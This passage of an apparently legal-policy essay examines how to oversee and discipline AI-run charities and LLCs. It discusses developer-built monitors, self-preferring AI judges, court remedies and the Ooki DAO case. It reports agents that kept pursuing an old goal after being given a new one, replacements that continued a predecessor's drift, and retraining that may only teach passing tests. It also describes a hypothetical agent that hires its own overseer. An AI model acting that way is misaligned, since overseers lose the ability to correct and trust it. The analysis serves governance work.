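The developer that rents an agent to the river archive might offer a monitoring tool in the same package. This would be cheap and convenient for a small charity, but the developer would decide what counted as a warning sign in its own product, and every warning would give the customer a reason to cancel. The Gujarat factories had a similar arrangement with their auditors, but here one company would be both the auditor and the business being audited.

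Without hiding anything, the developer could set the tool to report security breaches and unusual payments, which most customers worry about, and never design a test for neglect of a charitable purpose. Such a tool might flag the payment in case (a), where the agent buys $2 million of computers mostly for unrelated work, but in case (b) it could report no problems for five years.

A monitor may also favour its own model's work without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked language models to rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than other models', even where human judges saw no difference in quality. The effect was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. These models were much weaker than today's, and judging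 summaries differs from judging breaches of trust, but the result is a good reason to test a monitor for this bias before relying on it.

Developers' tools should not be banned, because a developer can examine its model's internal activity and an outsider usually cannot. The enforcer should receive reports from the developer's tool and also use an independent one. It could test both, for example by occasionally adding a made-up purchase to a copy of the archive's records, an approach modeled on the repeated measurements in Gujarat. A monitor that missed a fictitious $2 million order would probably miss a real one. The tests must be unannounced and run by someone the developer does not pay.

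### An entity that can pay its overseers

A rich AI-run entity could try to influence its enforcers directly, as the Bishop Estate did when it put legislators on its payroll. Federal tax law forbids charities to campaign for or against candidates and limits their lobbying, but an LLC with a non-charitable purpose has much more freedom to spend on politics. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, often in contests that attract little attention, so a modest sum could affect the result.

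The AI developer Anthropic has given millions of dollars to Public First Action, a political organisation, according to News From The States. Such a gift is lawful, and a company may sincerely want stricter rules for its industry. But if a developer helped to elect an attorney general, that attorney general would have a reason to favour it when supervising charities that use its agents. The attorney general should then pass any complaint about the developer's product to another state or to an independent lawyer.

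Hiring would be harder to detect than campaign spending, and the agent might have no corrupt intention. Suppose the river archive needs someone to check old flood records, and its agent searches for the best-qualified person. It could easily choose the retired hydrologist who is supposed to be watching it, and offer $60,000 for a year's work. The appointment would be sensible and the work useful to the archive, but by the end of the year most of the hydrologist's income would depend on the agent's approval.

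The trust document could prevent this by ending the enforcer's appointment as soon as the enforcer, or a close relative, accepts any other payment from the archive. It should also bar the archive from hiring an enforcer for two years after the appointment ends, since the prospect of a job can influence someone as much as the job itself. The bank that holds the archive's money could check each payment against a list of names, so the rule would not depend on the agent or the hydrologist reporting the payment.

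## What a court can order against an AI-run entity

Even an independent enforcer who wins in court needs an order that changes what the entity does. People usually obey court orders because they fear losing their money, position or liberty. An AI agent owns no money and cannot go to jail, so some of the usual orders work only if they also apply to a person or company the agent depends on.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Remedies for breach of trust* contains the Uniform Trust Code's list of orders. A court can make a trustee perform its duties, stop a breach before it happens, demand an account, order repayment, suspend or remove the trustee, put someone else in charge, and recover property from third parties. The list ends with "any other appropriate relief", so a judge could probably order a change of agent without a new statute. Courts have similar powers over nonprofit corporations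 and their directors.

### Injunctions and accounts

An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it, and a judge can fine or jail anyone who disobeys. If human trustees or directors control the bank account, they would have to overrule the agent or face punishment themselves. A memberless LLC may have nobody to jail, and any fine would come out of the money meant for the LLC's purpose.

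Writing the injunction into the agent's instructions would not guarantee that the agent obeys it. When Menon and colleagues changed their agents' goal partway through an experiment, some models kept pursuing the old one. A safer order would also bind the companies the agent relies on. If a court orders the entity's bank to block payments above $10,000, the limit holds whatever the agent decides.

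An order to account makes a trustee explain what it has done with the property. An AI agent could produce thousands of pages of explanation within minutes, but they could be as unreliable as any other record it writes. The court should therefore also demand statements from the bank and logs from the model's vendor, and order the vendor to preserve the version of the model that the entity used so that an expert can test it.

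The Delaware General Assembly's draft would make intent easier to prove. It presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen, so an AIC could not easily defend itself by arguing that software has no intentions.

### When the wrongdoer owns nothing

A licensed trust company that approved an agent's purchases could repay the loss out of its own money, but the agent could not. In a memberless LLC, the wrongdoer and the victim are the same company, so an order to repay would only move money between its own accounts.

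A capital requirement is one substitute. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC would have to hold a minimum amount, set by the Secretary of State, in cash or investments it could quickly sell. Its assets would also have to exceed its debts by more than that amount, and its owner would have to make up any shortfall. This would help an unpaid supplier or an injured customer, but it would do less to protect the company's purpose, because the reserve belongs to the same company that has departed from it.

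A bond would protect the purpose better. A separate company, the surety, promises to pay if the manager breaches its duties, and courts already require bonds from some trustees. At a premium of 1 percent, a $2 million bond would cost the river archive $20,000 a year, about 7 percent of its budget. A surety that pays out normally tries to recover the money from the wrongdoer. That may be harder when the wrongdoer is an AI agent, so the premium could be higher, and the surety would want to inspect the agent first.

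Insurance could cover the directors' mistakes. Delaware's draft allows, but does not require, an AIC to insure against liabilities connected with its owner's role. Neither insurance nor a bond would help much when an agent neglects the purpose and leaves the money unspent, because there is no financial loss to claim.

The remaining substitute is to make a person pay. Delaware's draft does this to an owner who allows business outside the stated purpose, but an ownerless entity needs someone else to be liable. A founder who has fully left is a poor choice because they can no longer stop the agent. Whoever still pays for its servers or maintains its software can stop it, so legislators could make that person liable for losses that occur after they learn of a breach and fail to act. Legislators should cap the amount, or sensible people would refuse to maintain these entities.

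Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should also give AI agents incentives. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so one running an A-corp would have reason to avoid conduct that cost the company more in damages than it gained. The agent does not have to be conscious for this to work, but the penalty has to fall on the agent responsible. The idea suits a business better than a charity, because fining a charity would mainly hurt the people it serves. Selling an agent's unauthorised computers and returning the proceeds to the charity would be a much better penalty.

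### *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*

The most useful precedent concerns Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) with no officers and no known address. Until August 2021, a company called bZeroX ran software that let people bet on the prices of digital currencies. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, then handed control to the DAO, which was later named Ooki DAO. Token holders voted on how to use its administrator keys, which could change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders wanted to make the business "enforcement-proof". Ooki DAO was not an AI-run entity, because people cast the votes, but a court could face the same obstacles with an AI-run entity.

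A lawsuit normally begins with service, the formal delivery of the court papers to the defendant. The CFTC could not find anyone authorised to accept the papers for Ooki DAO, so in September 2022 it submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. Soon afterwards, someone posted in the forum acknowledging the lawsuit and discussing what to do next.

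Four outside groups objected that Ooki DAO was a technology and not an entity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023), they argued that suing it made as much sense as suing "the internet". Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He held that the token holders were a group of people with a common purpose, which a plaintiff can sue under its common name in California, and that the group had received actual notice. He had also made the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

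Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so the judge accepted the CFTC's factual allegations without a trial and ruled for the agency by default on June 8, 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) imposed a $643,542 penalty and permanent bans on trading and registration, and ordered Ooki DAO to take down its trading website. American web hosts and domain registrars that learned of the order also had to remove the pages, keep related documents and report any other Ooki DAO site. Judge Orrick explained in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that removing the website might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

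The CFTC (2023) called its default judgment against Ooki DAO a "sweeping victory". The agency had shown that a regulator could bring such an organisation before a court, and it had a practical way to cut off ordinary users, though skilled users could still reach the trading software without the website. Collecting the penalty looked much harder. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* cites an unverified figure of more than $3 million for the treasury, over four times the penalty, but adds that the people with the keys were probably outside the United States and unlikely to release the funds. The founders had already settled with the CFTC, and the judgment did not hold any other member personally liable.

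Orrick called Ooki DAO's failure to appear a strategic decision. Kramer Levin thinks it more likely that no individual had a reason to pay for everyone's defence. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. An AI-run LLC could avoid a default judgment by keeping a lawyer on retainer, as Bayern suggests. The lawyer would also help an enforcer, because they would owe duties to the court and could pass on its orders.

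### Later rulings on DAOs

Other courts have considered the liability of the people behind the organisation. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* describes an earlier ruling from 2023, also in California, that anyone who held a DAO's governance tokens at the relevant time could be liable for all the harm the DAO caused.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a separate company, Dolphin CL, entered the case to prevent a default judgment (Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*). It argued that Lido DAO was only software. The court replied that Lido's alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people", about 70 of whom were employees (Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*). In November 2024, the court refused to dismiss claims that some of Lido's investors were liable as general partners (Winston & Strawn's *DAOs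 Watch Out* (2024)). Both rulings came before anyone had proved the facts.

These decisions would help an enforcer less against an AI agent acting alone. Orrick relied on a "group of two or more persons", and nobody disputed that the token holders were persons. If an agent had no members and no registered company, the argument that it was only software would be much stronger. The partnership theory also requires co-owners running a business for profit, which an ownerless charity does not have. An enforcer is better off if the entity is a registered LLC, even a memberless one, because the enforcer can sue the LLC by name.

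### Papers, keys, servers and copies

Registration also makes it easier to serve court papers, since American states generally require an LLC to name a registered agent, a person or company that accepts them. Delaware's draft would go further by requiring an AIC's registered agent to have a staffed office in the state and more than 50 clients that are not AICs. The registered agent would forward the papers to the AIC and to a human representative of the AIC's owner. If the registered agent could not be served, the plaintiff could deliver the papers to the Secretary of State. Other AI-run entities should have a human contact too, because an AI agent that controls an entity's only inbox could ignore a lawsuit.

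Assets are harder for a court to reach if a cryptographic key controls them. A bank can obey a court order, but digital currency on a blockchain moves only if someone uses the right key. The simplest precaution is to keep an entity's money in an ordinary bank. If it must hold digital currency, its founder can require two of three keys for every payment and give one each to the agent, the trustee and the enforcer. The trustee and enforcer could then move the money without the agent.

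The orders to web hosts and registrars in *Ooki DAO* covered only services provided in the United States. If an AI-run entity rents its model from an American vendor, a U.S. court can probably order the vendor to stop serving the entity. But an agent that uses a downloadable model on a foreign server could keep running, and the enforcer would then need help from a court in that country. Courts often refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so an order to return money to the entity would have a better chance abroad than a fine.

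Copies of the agent create a similar problem, because a court may never know whether it has found them all. But it can take away their authority to act for the entity. It could declare that the agent's decisions no longer bind the entity and send that declaration to the entity's bank, suppliers and vendor. The remaining copies might keep running, but they would have no right to the entity's money. The digital certificate proposed for A-corps would make this easier, because cancelling it would end every copy's authority at once.

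### Receivers and replacement agents

Removing a human trustee achieves little if the successor follows the same agent, so the court also has to deal with the agent. The best first step is to appoint a receiver, who takes control of the property and temporarily runs the entity. The Texas Property Code's *Remedies for Breach of Trust* expressly allows this, and the Massachusetts statute allows a court to appoint a "special fiduciary" to do the same job. A receiver can change the passwords, stop payments and keep useful services open while the court decides what to do next.

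If an AIC has no agent, Delaware's draft gives its owner 30 days to appoint a new one and makes the owner run the business in the meantime. An ownerless entity would need the receiver to do both. Courts hesitate to remove human trustees over minor faults, partly because removal can damage a person's reputation. Replacing software doesn't carry that risk, so a judge could reasonably order it on weaker evidence.

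Replacement is usually more practical than retraining. A small charity that rents a model can rewrite its instructions but cannot normally retrain it. A charity that runs a downloadable model could retrain it, but would have to show that the training had corrected the fault and not merely taught the model to pass the court's test. However, Menon and colleagues found that some replacements continued their predecessor's drift after receiving its records. The receiver should therefore give the new agent the purpose clause, new instructions and only records that someone has checked.

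Because the receiver chose the new agent, someone else should also assess it. The enforcer could hire an independent expert to test it, including on the decisions that the previous agent got wrong. For the first six months, the agent could make proposals while the receiver approved each payment. The court would then review the results before returning control to the directors or trustee. The enforcer would handle later checks. Reports alone may change very little, as with those of the Bishop Estate's court-appointed master, so the order should say what happens if the agent fails a check. The order could suspend the agent automatically until the court held a hearing.

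If no replacement works, a court can dissolve the entity. It would normally use cy-près to send a charity's assets to a similar purpose. It is much less clear where the assets of a memberless LLC with a non-charitable purpose would go, because LLC statutes usually send whatever is left to the members. The founder should therefore name a successor organisation in the operating agreement.

### Orders for the river archive

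In case (a), where the agent spends $2 million on computers mostly for unrelated work, the court should block further large payments and appoint a receiver. The receiver would stop the unrelated work, keep the $50,000 worth of computers that the archive needs for the year and sell the rest. The receiver should also replace the agent. If the surplus computers sold for $1.2 million, the loss would be $750,000. The court could order the directors, who approved the purchase, to repay that amount, although some states limit the liability of unpaid directors.

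In case (b), where the agent has taken most of the records offline and is saving the income, there is nothing to repay. The court should order the directors to put the records back online within, say, 90 days, and to have the weekly testing program send its results to the court. Five years of cuts at $270,000 a year would have saved $1.35 million, so the directors could not claim that they couldn't afford to reopen the archive. If they missed the deadline, the court could appoint a receiver and replace the agent. If the archive still did not reopen, the court could transfer the endowment to a university library that would run it.

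In case (c), the switch to satellite measurements is lawful, so the court should dismiss the claim and leave the agent in place. If the donor had required records from the gauges, the court could permit the switch on condition that the directors published the accuracy tests and kept the old records online.
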